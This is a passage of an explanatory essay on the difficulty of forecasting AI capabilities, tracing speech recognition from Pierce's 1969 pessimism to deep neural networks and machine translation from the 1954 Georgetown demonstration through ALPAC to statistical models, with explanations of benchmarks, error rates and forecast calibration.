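# Why progress in AI capabilities is hard to predict: speech recognition, translation, object recognition and later surprises

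## What counts as predicting an AI capability

Phones now routinely transcribe speech, but in 1969 John Pierce, an engineer at Bell Labs, wrote to the *Journal of the Acoustical Society of America* that general-purpose speech recognition "seems far away" (quoted in IEEE's *Speech Rec*, 2021).

People have long made such forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI), the building of machines that do what otherwise takes human thought, with uneven accuracy. Speech recognition, translation and object recognition in photographs all improved sharply within a few years after experts said such progress was far off. The same later happened with the board game Go and research mathematics. Self-driving cars, however, arrived later than their makers had promised.

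Pierce's letter is hard to count as a miss, because "far away" names no year and decades did pass before ordinary people could dictate to a phone. The phrase also doesn't specify how many mistakes the machine may make or whose speech it has to handle. Nobody can score a forecast until those points are settled, and many disputes about who foresaw what in AI are about these points.

### Capabilities, milestones and benchmarks

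A capability is something an AI system can do to a stated standard, under stated conditions. "It transcribes speech" includes neither. The usual standard for speech is the word error rate, which is the number of words a transcript gets wrong, drops or adds, as a share of the words spoken. *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (2026) compares 41 speech recognisers on this measure, and the best of them, ElevenLabs' Scribe, averaged 6.72%. With music behind the speaker, the top ten systems had error rates between 2.63% and 3.96%; with background noise, the same ten ranged from 12.46% to 19.51%. These ten systems could therefore transcribe speech with fewer than one error in twenty words over music, but not over background noise.

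A milestone is a capability defined precisely enough that we can date when AI reached it. Such precision is hard to achieve. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) asked researchers when various tasks would become "feasible", meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories could build a system for the task within a year if it chose to. This makes the date a matter of judgement, since a task can be feasible before anyone has done it. One milestone in the same series of surveys was to play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker. In 2019 a program called Pluribus beat a group of players that included a World Series champion. Pluribus had not won the World Series itself, but three judges agreed that its result was enough to meet the milestone, according to Alexander's 2023 essay *Through a Glass Darkly*.

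A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems. Benchmarks remove much of the judgement from assessing a capability, but a score describes performance only on those items. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by over 100 experts, notes that scoring 90% on a programming benchmark does not imply that a model can build working applications. It also warns that a model's training material may contain the test questions, in which case a high score partly reflects memory.

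Benchmarks wear out, too. Saturation is the point at which scores are so near the maximum that the benchmark no longer separates systems. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, put a number on it for 60 tests of language models, which are AI systems that read and write text. They take the best score, s₁, and the fifth best, s₅, and ask whether the gap between them is larger than chance would produce:

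SE = √[ (s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n ]

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

S = exp(−R²)

Here n is the number of test items, SE is the standard error (roughly, how much the gap would vary by chance), and S is the saturation index, which runs from 0 to 1. Suppose a benchmark has 10,000 items, the best system scores 95% and the fifth best scores 93%. Then SE is about 0.034, R is about 0.6 and S is about 0.70, just inside the band labelled high. If the fifth best had scored 85%, S would be about 0.003.

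By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks were highly saturated, but that count depends on how the index is calculated. The formula divides by the square root of n to stop very large benchmarks from dominating. When Akhtar and colleagues divided by n instead, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same band, though their ranking barely changed. The index also uses the best score achieved so far in place of the maximum, so it can be high for a test on which all the leading systems are stuck at the same poor score. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation, and a new method may end it.

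Once a benchmark is saturated, forecasters can no longer use it to track progress. Systems may keep improving, but their scores stay flat until someone writes a harder test. Matching human performance does not necessarily saturate a benchmark, since systems can score above humans and still differ measurably from one another.

### As good as which person?

Many forecasts use human performance as the standard. In October 2016 a Microsoft team announced that its speech recogniser had reached it. *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (Xiong, Droppo and colleagues, 2016) used two sets of recorded phone calls: Switchboard, in which strangers discuss an assigned topic, and CallHome, in which friends and relatives chat. To measure human performance, the team added the recordings to the weekly workload of a commercial transcription firm without comment. One transcriber typed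 and a second corrected. The professionals had error rates of 5.9% on Switchboard and 11.3% on CallHome, while the recogniser had error rates of 5.8% and 11.0%.

Five months later, Saon, Kurata and colleagues at IBM measured human error rates again in *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (2017). Three transcribers, selected for the quality of their past work, listened to the audio three or four times each, and a senior colleague checked the results. The best transcriber had error rates of 5.1% and 6.8% on the two test sets. IBM's system had error rates of 5.5% and 10.3%, lower than those of Microsoft's system on both sets but higher than those of the best transcriber.

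Both teams calculated their human error rates correctly, but Microsoft measured professional transcribers on an ordinary working day, while IBM measured careful ones. On CallHome, the extra care alone cut the human error rate by two fifths. The comparison also favored the machines because 36 of the 40 Switchboard test speakers appeared in the recordings used to train them. Researchers had for years quoted an older figure of 4% for human error, which Xiong and colleagues could trace only to a "personal communication".

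The range of human performance can be far wider than that. *Personalized Automatic Speech Recognition for a Dysarthric and Tracheostomic Speaker* (2026) describes one Czech speaker whose speech is severely altered by a motor disorder and a breathing opening in the neck. Eight strangers tried to transcribe 25 utterances, and their character error rate averaged 1.182. A rate above 1 is possible because added characters count as errors. Four of the speaker's assistants averaged 0.708, and the best of them, at 0.423, did significantly better than the recogniser the researchers built for this speaker. Whether a system understands this speaker "as well as a person" therefore depends heavily on which person it is compared with.

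Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, argue that claims of human-level AI normally depend on the benchmark and on which people were easy to recruit. They propose rating a task by the share p of the world's population that could do it, on a logarithmic scale, L = −log_B(p). With B = 10, a task that one person in a hundred can do is at level 2. The weak point is p, because nobody has tested the whole world and they rely on a language model to extrapolate from the groups that researchers did test. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), where AGI means artificial general intelligence, or AI with abilities as broad as a person's, proposes a human baseline that is easier to collect. A representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education would get the same tasks, instructions and tools as the machine.

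Both proposals set a lower bar than a panel of specialists would, and a forecast of "human-level" performance by some year could be right if machines are compared with one group and wrong if they are compared with another. Forecasters also do not always mean the same event, and when they don't, their dates can't be compared. *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015), from AI Impacts, a research project that studies such forecasts, contrasts two AI researchers' ideas of a human-level machine. Pei Wang had in mind a machine that processes information on roughly the same principles as people, whatever its actual abilities. Nils Nilsson preferred to ask when AI could do around 80% of human jobs.

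### How a neural network learns

Most of the systems in these disputes are neural networks. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many numbers, called weights, which are set by training on examples rather than by hand.

A network that names the object in a photograph receives the picture's brightness values as a list of numbers. The first layer of simple units multiplies these numbers by its weights, adds up the results and passes them on. Each later layer does the same with what it receives, until the last layer produces a score for each possible object, such as "dog" or "bicycle". At the start the weights are random, and so are the answers. The training procedure compares each answer with the correct label, works out which way to change each weight to shrink the error, and changes it slightly. After many repetitions, the early layers typically respond to edges and simple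 shapes and the later ones to faces or whole objects, although no programmer specified these features. A language model learns in much the same way, but its task is to predict the next piece of a text, so the correct answers come from the text itself.

The data, or training examples, determine what a network can learn. IBM's recogniser was trained on recordings that were nearly all of the Switchboard kind, and it did much worse than people on family calls. Training compute is the total amount of calculation used to train a model. More of it allows a network with more weights to learn from more examples. The largest training runs now probably exceed 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and the training compute of the most compute-intensive models has grown about fivefold a year. Five more years at that rate would multiply it by roughly 3,000.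 Better methods have also cut the compute needed for a given level of performance by a factor of somewhere between two and six each year, a range wide enough to make any long projection unreliable.

When developers multiply training compute by ten, measured performance tends to improve by a predictable amount, and this has held while models grew a millionfold. Researchers call such relationships scaling laws. These laws predict technical scores, but what a system can do may change abruptly even when its score improves smoothly, so forecasting is harder than the laws make it look. For example, language models suddenly got better at adding large numbers once users prompted them to work step by step. Researchers still disagree about how predictable such jumps are.

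### Forecasts as probabilities

Someone who "predicts" a capability for 2040 may mean that it is more likely than not by then, or that it is nearly certain. A usable forecast gives a probability for a date, such as a 30% chance by 2035. Several such pairs give an approximate probability distribution over the years in which the capability might arrive. Grace and colleagues collected three pairs from each respondent for each milestone, fitted a smooth curve through them and averaged the curves. The year reported in headlines is when the averaged curve crosses 50%. The capability is as likely to arrive before that year as after it, and it would not be surprising if it arrived some years earlier or later.

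Small changes in wording change these estimates a lot. When the survey gave people a probability and asked for the year, they put an even chance of machines outperforming humans at every task 17 years away, compared with 34 years when it gave them years and asked for the probability.

The median forecast of a group is the value that half of the members' forecasts fall below and half above. If five people say 2028, 2030, 2035, 2050 and 2100, the median is 2035, while the mean is close to 2049. The median is less affected by extreme answers, but it doesn't show how much the forecasters disagree. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports a 2025 survey on whether AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous questions in mathematics, by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance at 81% and another quarter at 30%. A solution by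 then would favour the 81% forecast over the 30% forecast by a ratio of 2.7 to 1, but it would not refute the lower forecast, because events with a 30% chance happen often.

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen, so it has to be judged over many forecasts. One event happening after a 10% forecast does not show that the forecast was wrong. But if a forecaster gives 10% to each of forty events, about four should happen, and if twenty do, the forecasts were wrong. If the 10% forecasts were correct and the events independent, the probability of twenty or more happening would be about two in ten billion.

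AI milestones are rarely independent, which weakens the test, because one good system can reach several at once. ChatGPT accounted for five on the list that Alexander checked. Even so, his tally for a 2022 survey looks like a real failure of calibration. Nine milestones had been reached by mid-2023, and the experts had given eight of them less than a 10% chance of arriving that early. Those eight should be compared with all 32 milestones on the list, including the ones that had not been reached. If the experts had given every milestone a chance just under 10%, about three would have been expected by then. Part of the error was about the present, since a few of the eight had already been reached when the survey went out.

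### Whether, when, and when it matters

There are three separate questions about an AI capability: whether a machine can do something at all, when a machine will first do it, and when that will make a difference in use. Evidence on one is of little help in answering the others. We can have a sound argument that nothing rules out a machine translator without knowing when one will be built, and the lack of a product on sale does not show that no laboratory could build one. Pierce's "far away" was an answer about timing, and he was commenting on use when he called the special-purpose recognisers of his day "severely limited".

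Grace and colleagues tried to keep the last two questions separate by telling respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption." They suspect that some respondents ignored the instruction.

The delay between a capability and its use varies by field. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that software developers widely adopted AI coding assistants within one to four years of their release, while medical systems that match human diagnosticians in research settings often need another three to five years for regulatory approval, integration into clinics and physician training. Experts also expected self-driving vehicles to remain limited in 2030, citing obstacles such as regulation, infrastructure and public resistance. A forecast of widespread use can therefore fail even if it is based on a good forecast of the underlying capability.

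### The forecasts nobody remembers

Speech recognition and Go are famous cases because they surprised people. Forecasts that came true make poor anecdotes, so hardly anyone collects them. If half of a hundred forecasts predicted a capability too early and half too late, a writer who picked the ten most startling arrivals would find that experts had underestimated AI in every case, even though the full set was not biased in either direction.

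Some accurate forecasts have been forgotten. Experts surveyed in 2016 gave AI an even chance of writing a good high-school history essay by 2023, and Alexander judged that it did so that year. He also counted six milestones in the survey that had arrived later than the experts' median date and six that had arrived earlier. Such a count is biased toward early arrivals, because an event forecast for 2060 can already have arrived early but cannot yet be late.

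Selection can also favor optimistic predictions. People who are hopeful about AI are more likely to become AI experts, and near-term predictions are more likely to be published than long-term ones. AI Impacts guessed that the first effect makes median predicted dates around two decades earlier, and the second less than one decade earlier. An archive of old quotations may therefore overrepresent premature promises, just as a list of famous surprises overrepresents overcautious experts.

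To learn which way experts usually err, researchers can fix the questions before anyone knows the answers and then score all of them. Repeated surveys, such as the one behind AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, make this possible, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* does it for a single year. Counting famous cases will not show which way experts usually err, but these cases do record experts' reasons, which can be checked against what engineers later built.

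## Speech recognition, from Pierce's letter of 1969 to deep neural networks

Pierce was pessimistic mainly because of how people listen. According to Furui's (2015) summary of his argument in *Whither Speech Recognition?*, a retrospective named after Pierce's letter, people get very little of what someone says from the sound itself and fill in the rest from memory. On a noisy train, a native English speaker can follow a conversation that a foreigner with fluent English cannot, though the same sound reaches both. Pierce concluded that no machine would transcribe general speech without a native speaker's intelligence and knowledge of the language.

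The speech recognisers of the time gave Pierce little reason to think otherwise. Bell Labs built one, Audrey, in 1952. According to *Speech Recognition* (2021), it handled only digits, spoken one at a time by a single speaker, and identified them by their formants, the resonant frequencies of the voice. In 1969 Pierce put the accuracy of the best recognisers at about 95% of words, for small vocabularies and few speakers, and saw no economically sound use for them.

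He also called the research a deception and a waste of money, and said it had produced experience but no real experiments. His opinion carried weight because he was a senior research manager at Bell Labs and had chaired ALPAC, the committee whose 1966 report damaged American funding for machine translation. Bell Labs stopped its work on speech recognition. Furui says the work resumed some years later under Itakura, a researcher on loan from the Japanese telephone company NTT.

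Pierce had claimed that sound alone does not determine the words, and that only something like human understanding can supply the missing information. The engineers who returned to the problem accepted the first claim but tried to supply that information with statistics.

### Counting the errors

To follow their progress we need the word error rate in its exact form:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

S, D and I are the numbers of substitutions (wrong words), deletions (missing words) and insertions (added words), and N is the number of words actually spoken. Suppose someone says the nine words "we can meet on the third floor after lunch", and the transcript reads "we can't meet on third floor after the lunch". The transcript has one substitution ("can't"), one deletion ("the" before "third") and one insertion ("the" before "lunch"), so the rate is 3/9, or 33%. All three errors count equally, although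 only "can't" reverses the meaning of the sentence.

### The statistical recogniser

From the 1980s until about 2010, most speech recognisers combined a hidden Markov model, Gaussian mixtures and word statistics. *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition* (Hinton, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes these systems in detail because it presents deep neural networks as a replacement for part of them.

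The program first cuts the recording into frames, typically a hundredth of a second apart, and reduces each frame to a few dozen numbers that describe its mix of frequencies.

The hidden Markov model represents speech as a chain of states, usually three for each speech sound, corresponding roughly to its beginning, middle and end. At each frame, the model either stays in its current state or moves to the next, with set probabilities. The same model can fit a long or short vowel, because the long one spends more frames in each state. The states are "hidden" because the recording contains only sound, and the program has to calculate which states most probably produced it. Since a vowel sounds different after "b" than after "s", large systems had separate states for each sound in each context and merged those that were nearly alike. One Microsoft system had 9,304 states after merging.

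The Gaussian mixtures score the acoustics. For every state s, the program needs the probability of observing a frame x if the speaker is in that state. A Gaussian is the ordinary bell curve, and a single one is too simple, because different people produce the same sound differently. Designers therefore added several together:

p(x | s) = Σₖ cₖ N(x; μₖ, σₖ²)

Each curve N has its own centre μₖ, spread σₖ² and weight cₖ. The Microsoft system used 40 curves per state. Engineers used the expectation-maximisation algorithm to fit the curves. It alternates between estimating which state produced each frame and adjusting the curves to match those estimates. Hinton and colleagues called its introduction in the 1970s the biggest single advance in the field.

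The last component, the language model, holds statistics on which words follow which. The blogger Robert Fortner gives an example in *Rest in Peas* (2010): "serve as the inspiration" is ten times more likely than the similar-sounding "serve as the installation". The program looks for the word sequence W that maximises the product of two probabilities, given the whole recording X:

p(X | W) × P(W)

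Suppose the sound fits "installation" three times better than "inspiration", but the language model gives "inspiration" ten times the probability of "installation". Multiplying the two makes "inspiration" about 3.3 times as likely, so the program puts it in the transcript. Like Pierce's train passenger, the program relies on expectation where the sound is unclear, but it does so crudely, without understanding what "inspiration" means.

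### The stall of the 2000s

Statistical methods worked very well for a while. According to Fortner, recognisers got 90% of words wrong in 1993, under 50% in 1995 and about 20% in 2001. In *Speech recognition technology*, Levinson (1995) introduced two papers according to which machines made only about ten times as many errors as humans, and steady improvements should close the gap. Levinson thought machines were much further behind and that a revolution in thinking was needed.

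Then accuracy stopped rising. Fortner wrote in 2010 that it had stayed at about 80% since 2001, compared with up to 98% for people, and that more data and faster computers had not helped. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University had checked in 2006 and found no change. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had moved its funding elsewhere.

Fortner's explanation was close to Pierce's. He argued that the sound does not carry enough information, even with statistics from terabytes of text, and that recognisers also needed grammar and meaning. Work on those had stalled too. Programs that analysed the grammar of unrestricted text were about 80% accurate, and in 2005 Microsoft had shelved MindNet, a project to work out the meanings of words from dictionaries and encyclopedias. Some leading speech researchers had proposed studying how the brain processes language, which Fortner took as an admission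 that recognition would have to wait for artificial intelligence.

The essay annoyed people in the industry. Speech Technology's *Why We Don't Have HAL 9000...Yet* called it "poorly informed" and compared it to declaring aeronautical engineering dead because airliners can't reach the moon. Gizmodo's *Speech Recognition Isn’t Dead* accepted that dictation on desktop computers was in decline but pointed to mobile phones, where people needed only short commands and searches. Neither article disputed the flat curve. Fortner wrongly wrote that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which ran the standard tests, had last measured conversational speech in 2002. According to NIST, the test series that began that year continued, and its 2003 recordings of phone calls soon became important.

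Progress had indeed plateaued. Even in 2011, a strong conventional system that combined several recognisers and was trained on 2,000 hours of calls still had an error rate of 17% to 19%. Forecasters would have expected machines to match people within a few years if they extended the trend of the 1990s, but never if they extended that of the 2000s.

### What speech researchers expected

Speech recognition researchers have been asked for forecasts more consistently than researchers in most other fields. *Progress and Prospects for Spoken Language Technology* (Moore and Marxer, 2023) reports five surveys, six years apart, of people attending the main workshop on automatic speech recognition. Respondents read a list of statements and, for each one, gave the year, past or future, when it would come true, or answered "never". Twelve statements appeared in all five surveys, including one that recognition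 accuracy would equal that of the average human transcriber.

| Survey | Respondents | Median year for equalling the average transcriber | "Never" for that statement | Median wait over all twelve statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 81 | 2020 | 9% | 13 years |
| 2003 | 105 | 2030 | 19% | 17 years |
| 2009 | 127 | 2035 | 19% | 19 years |
| 2015 | 61 | 2030 | 4% | 10 years |
| 2021 | 21 | 2030 | 0% | 9 years |

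The 1997 answers were so pessimistic that the workshop decided not to publish them, fearing how funding agencies might react. They were published in 2005 with the 2003 answers. In 2009, respondents thought the typical statement was further from coming true than respondents had thought in 1997, and 28% of all answers were "never". Optimism did not correlate with years spent in the field.

The respondents also expected hidden Markov models to last. In 2003 they were asked when most recognisers would have completely abandoned them. The median answer was 2040, and 41% said never. In 2009 the median was 2033, and 29% said never. In 2015 the median was 2025.

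The groups of volunteers were small, especially in 2021, and their answers cluster on round years, so a five-year shift in a median may mean little. Pessimism rose to its peak in 2009, just before the largest improvement in decades. That rise is harder to dismiss, because it appears in both the median waits and the share of "never" answers.

### A deep network for the sounds

In June 2010 George Dahl, a University of Toronto student with experience training deep neural networks, started an internship at Microsoft. These networks have many layers between input and output. The team used one only to score sounds, and kept the hidden Markov model and the language model.

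The network receives the numbers for eleven frames, the current one and five on either side, and gives a probability for each of the thousands of states. These probabilities are the wrong way round for the rest of the system. The network gives p(s | x), the probability of a state given the sound, while the hidden Markov model needs p(x | s), the probability of the sound given the state. Bayes' rule converts one into the other:

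p(x | s) ∝ p(s | x) / p(s)

Here p(s) is the fraction of training frames in state s. The omitted factor is the same for every state, so it doesn't affect which one scores best. Suppose the network gives one state a probability of 0.6 and another 0.3, but the first makes up 0.4% of the training frames and the second 0.1%. Dividing each probability by the state's fraction of frames gives 150 and 300, so the frame counts as stronger evidence for the second state.

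Seide, Li and Yu (2011), in *Conversational Speech Transcription Using Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks*, tested a deep neural network on phone calls from NIST's 2003 evaluation. The error rate fell from 27.4% with Gaussian mixtures to 18.5% with the network. Both systems were trained on the same 309 hours of calls and used the same language model, so the gain came from better modeling of the sound. The network also matched a conventional system trained on 2,000 hours.

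Hinton and colleagues report that a network with a single hidden layer and one frame as input had an error rate of 29.4%, worse than the Gaussian mixtures. Adding the neighbouring frames reduced it to 25.7%. Arranging the same number of weights, about 45 million, in seven layers reduced it to 19.6%, and refinements accounted for the rest of the improvement. Depth made the largest difference, so an engineer who had tried only a shallow network would have found little reason to continue.

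Around 1990, speech researchers trained networks with one hidden layer to predict the states of a hidden Markov model, the same arrangement Microsoft returned to twenty years later. Neither the computers nor the training methods of the time could handle many layers and a lot of data. The shallow networks were not good enough to displace Gaussian mixtures, and most of the field moved on. The main change by 2010 was that graphics processors built for computer games could do the calculations quickly. Researchers also had larger collections of transcribed speech and some new ideas about training.

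### Who saw it coming

The researchers expected a smaller improvement. The team had already cut errors by 16% on spoken web searches, and Seide hoped for a cut of 16% to 20% on phone calls. He recalls in *Speech Recognition Leaps Forward* (Chang, 2011) that he tested each new version of the network as it emerged from a training run of about 20 days, and that the reduction passed 30%. He also says that researchers had commonly assumed a neural network could not handle hundreds or thousands of separate states. By 2013 the reduction on this benchmark exceeded 40%. Seide called this "arguably the largest gain obtained through a single technology" in the field in *Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks for Large Vocabulary Speech Recognition* (2013).

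An early sign came in 2009, when deep networks beat the best published results on TIMIT, a small collection of recorded sentences used for trying out ideas. But at about the same time another group got a similar improvement on TIMIT with conventional techniques, and gains on TIMIT often failed to carry over to larger tasks. A sensible forecaster who saw the result could have raised their estimate of the odds of a breakthrough only somewhat.

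Even after it worked, the researchers were at first unsure why. They initially credited pretraining, in which each layer learns to model the structure of the sound before the network sees any labels. The 2012 paper largely withdraws that explanation. On the phone calls, pretraining lowered the error rate by less than one percentage point, and most of the benefit came from the neighbouring frames and the thousands of context-dependent states.

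Unusually, that paper had authors from four competing groups, at the University of Toronto, Microsoft, Google and IBM. The groups had tried deep networks on five large tasks, and the networks performed best on all of them, though by very different margins.

| Task | Hours of training speech | Error with Gaussian mixtures | Error with deep network | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone calls (Switchboard) | 309 | 27.4% | 18.5% | 32% |
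| Google Voice Input | 5,870 | 16.0% | 12.3% | 23% |
| Bing voice search (whole sentences wrong) | 24 | 36.2% | 30.4% | 16% |
| YouTube videos | 1,400 | 52.3% | 47.6% | 9% |
| Broadcast news | 50 | 18.8% | 17.5% | 7% |

In the Google Voice Input row, the Gaussian system was trained on far more speech than the network, so the comparison understates the gain. Even so, the spread in the last column matters, because if the first published test had been on broadcast news, the method would have looked like another modest improvement. Agreement among four rival groups was better evidence for the method than the size of any single result.

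### From 2012 to the parity dispute

Researchers soon used neural networks for more than scoring sounds. On the Switchboard calls in NIST's 2000 test, Microsoft's error rate had been 23.6% with Gaussian mixtures and 16.1% with the deep network of 2011. In 2016, Xiong and colleagues announced human parity with a system that had an error rate of 5.8% on the same calls. They used several kinds of neural network for the acoustics and more for the language model, then combined the resulting systems. IBM's rival system used a network design from image recognition.

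Saon and colleagues at IBM rejected Microsoft's claim of human parity because their careful transcribers had made fewer errors than Microsoft's transcribers. On Switchboard calls between strangers, the two human error rates differ by less than a point. That gap is small compared with the fall of almost 18 points in machine error, and the best published system has since reached an error rate of 4.3%. IBM's objection was stronger for calls between friends and relatives, where its own recogniser still made many more errors than the best transcriber. The phrase "human parity in conversational speech" therefore overstated what Microsoft had achieved.

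How wrong the surveyed researchers were also depends on this dispute. If 2016 counts as the year machines equalled the average transcriber, the 1997 group missed by four years and the 2009 group by nineteen, despite being twelve years closer to the event. But respondents could name a year in the past, and in 2021 the median answer was still 2030. At least half of that small group evidently did not think Microsoft had already reached that level, and by their standard the 2009 forecast of 2035 could still prove close.

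Clean speech is no longer a difficult test for speech recognisers. As of April 2026, Codesota's *Speech Recognition Benchmarks* lists error rates of 1.5% to 2% for modern systems on the clean part of LibriSpeech, a collection of read audiobooks. That is about the lowest rate anyone can measure, given the mistakes in the reference transcripts. Researchers now test systems on noisy recordings, several speakers at once and many languages. Noise remains a problem even for the best of the 41 recognisers compared in 2026.

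Accents and less widely recorded languages are difficult for a different reason: there is too little speech to train on. Google could collect thousands of hours from its English-speaking users, but most languages have nothing comparable. In 2012 Hinton and colleagues expected pretraining to be far more useful for languages with little transcribed speech, because much of pretraining needs no transcripts. A low average error rate on English test sets is therefore weak evidence of how well a system will recognize speakers of minority languages, or people whose English differs from the English in the recordings.

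### Was Pierce wrong?

Pierce was right that speech recognition was hard and that sound alone would not solve it. The successful systems described here all used knowledge of which words are likely. Google had no strong language model for YouTube videos, and in 2012 its transcripts of them still had nearly half the words wrong, even with a deep network.

Pierce was wrong about how much understanding a machine would need. The 2011 system had nothing resembling a native speaker's intelligence, and its knowledge of language consisted of counts of short word sequences. It removed about a third of the errors on phone calls without improving that knowledge. Those errors had come from poor scoring of the sound, although both Pierce and Fortner would have attributed them to a lack of understanding. People rely on meaning when they listen, but a machine's errors can have other causes, and neither Pierce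 nor Fortner had a way to measure how many came from a lack of understanding.

A defender of Pierce could reply that later language models contain a great deal of knowledge about language, and that machines still struggle in noise like that around his train passenger. I think this is a fair point about the remaining errors, but it doesn't support his case for giving up the research.

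## Machine translation, from the ALPAC report to neural networks and language models

Pierce had been similarly pessimistic about machine translation before he wrote his letter on speech. In 1966 ALPAC, the committee he chaired, told the US government to expect no useful systems in the near future. The committee was reacting to a decade of promises that had been too optimistic.

### The demonstration of 1954

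On 7 January 1954, IBM and Georgetown University showed journalists a computer that translated Russian into English. An operator who knew no Russian entered sentences about starch, dynamite and military courts, and the machine printed readable English. As Hutchins recounts in *The first public demonstration of machine translation*, the system had six rules and 250 word stems and endings, and its designers had chosen the sentences.

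Léon Dostert, who led the Georgetown side, forecast that "five, perhaps three, years hence" computers might be translating important kinds of text in several languages. He also expected 100 rules to be enough for 20,000 words, according to Hutchins (2004). He was projecting from one tiny system, run only on sentences its designers had prepared for, to eighty times the vocabulary with about seventeen times the rules.

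### The box in the pen

The philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel became the first person to hold a research post in machine translation, at MIT in 1951. By 1953 he already thought that accurate, fully automatic translation was out of the question in the near future, because it would require storage for trillions of bits, machines that learn, or both (Bar-Hillel, 1953).

Bar-Hillel's best-known argument, in *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (1960), uses a children's story in which Little John looks for his toy box and finally finds it: "The box was in the pen." Every reader takes "pen" to mean a playpen rather than a writing tool, but Bar-Hillel claimed that no "existing or imaginable program" would, even if those were the word's only two meanings.

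Readers choose correctly because they know roughly how big toy boxes, playpens and writing pens are, though the story doesn't mention size. Warren Weaver, whose 1949 memorandum had started much of the research, expected a machine to settle a word's meaning by looking at enough of the words around it. Bar-Hillel replied that more context helps only a reader who already knows about the world. To show how little neighbouring words can settle, he gave two sentences made of the same words. The pen is for writing in "The pen was in the inkstand" but not in "The inkstand was in the pen".

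Bar-Hillel's colleagues usually suggested giving the machine the missing knowledge. He answered that this would require a "universal encyclopedia", which he called "utterly chimerical", because people know infinitely many facts. Someone who knows a room contains eight chairs also knows it contains more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on. People infer such facts when they need them, and nobody had a serious proposal for making a machine do the same.

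Bar-Hillel also warned against judging the remaining work by the progress so far. A twenty-word Russian sentence might allow tens of thousands of combinations of word meanings. A program that cuts these to about eighty seems nearly finished, but that many remain if just four words still have three possible translations each (3⁴ = 81), and a wrong choice for any of the four can spoil the sentence. He expected the last 20% of the work to take many times the effort of the first 80%, and a few percent to be impossible with any conceivable effort.

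Bar-Hillel admitted that he had no idea how often sentences like the one about the pen occur. His argument depended only on their occurring sometimes, because a service that promises translations of human quality would then need a human editor.

He made two forecasts. The first, that fully automatic translation of high quality would not come in the "foreseeable future", held for decades. The second had no time limit. Bar-Hillel (1962) put it most strongly, writing that even for scientific texts, machine quality "will never approach that of qualified human translators".

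### ALPAC counts the cost

ALPAC (1966) examined whether machine translation was worth what the government paid for it. Federal agencies had spent about $20 million on it and related work over ten years. In a test with physics texts, readers of unedited machine translations were 21% slower than readers of human translations and understood 29% less. Human editors could correct the machine output, but editing made it expensive. The US Air Force paid $36 per 1,000 Russian words for edited machine translation, while a government service that used part-time specialists charged $16 per 1,000 English words for better work.

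ALPAC printed samples of machine translations of a Russian article on space biology. The Air Force system produced "cages of different fabrics in culture" where another system had "cells of different tissues", because the Russian words for cell and tissue also mean cage and fabric. A successor of the Georgetown system translated the Russian term for guinea pigs as "maritime piglets". ALPAC found this output less readable than the 1954 sentences, and called early results on simple or selected text "deceptively encouraging".

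The committee saw "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation" and thought a sudden success very unlikely. Victor Yngve, an MIT researcher whom Pierce had consulted, agreed about the present but was convinced that fully automatic translation would one day be feasible. He said it was "anybody's guess" how soon.

ALPAC wanted the government to go on supporting linguistics as a science. Even so, its report ended substantial American funding for machine translation for some twenty years, according to Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*. ALPAC had predicted that no useful general system would appear soon, and none did, but the forecast is hard to score because the funding cut also prevented much of the work that could have proved it wrong.

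### Learning from translated texts

Researchers first tried to improve the rules by adding knowledge of grammar and meaning, but the results were disappointing. Large collections of text changed the field in the 1990s, as Prószéky notes in *Almost fifty years after the (first?) ALPAC report*. Around 1990, a team at IBM with a background in speech recognition began training translation systems on the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which exist in English and French. Bar-Hillel had already rejected this approach in his 1960 survey, *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages*, which has a section against the "overestimation of statistics".

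To translate a French sentence f, the IBM program looks for the English sentence e that maximises

P(e) × P(f | e)

This is the formula used in speech recognition, with French text in place of sound. P(e) comes from a language model and is higher for fluent English. P(f | e) comes from the translation model and is higher when the English accounts for the French words.

The program has to learn which words correspond from sentence pairs in which nobody has marked them. Suppose it has only two pairs, "the house / la maison" and "the flower / la fleur". At first it treats every word pairing within a sentence pair as equally likely. "La" occurs with "the" in both pairs, so after one round of counting the program gives "la" a probability of 1/2 as the translation of "the", and "maison" and "fleur" 1/4 each. For "house" it gives "la" and "maison" 1/2 each. In the second round it attributes "maison"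 mostly to "house", because "maison" now has a higher probability as a translation of "house" than of "the". The probability of "maison" given "house" rises to 4/7, and further rounds push it towards 1. This is the expectation-maximisation algorithm that speech engineers used to fit their Gaussian curves.

Later systems stored whole phrases with their translations, which helped with idioms and local word order. Google Translate worked this way until 2016. Such a system can often pick the right translation of "pen" if "ink" is next to it, but it doesn't represent the size of a box.

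### Scoring a translation

A sentence has many good translations, so researchers can't simply count wrong words. In 2002 another IBM team proposed BLEU, which measures overlap with a human reference translation:

BLEU = BP × (p₁ p₂ p₃ p₄)^(1/4)

Here p₁ is the share of single words in the machine's output that also occur in the reference, p₂ the share of two-word sequences, and so on up to four-word sequences. BP is a penalty for output shorter than the reference. Researchers often multiply the result by 100.

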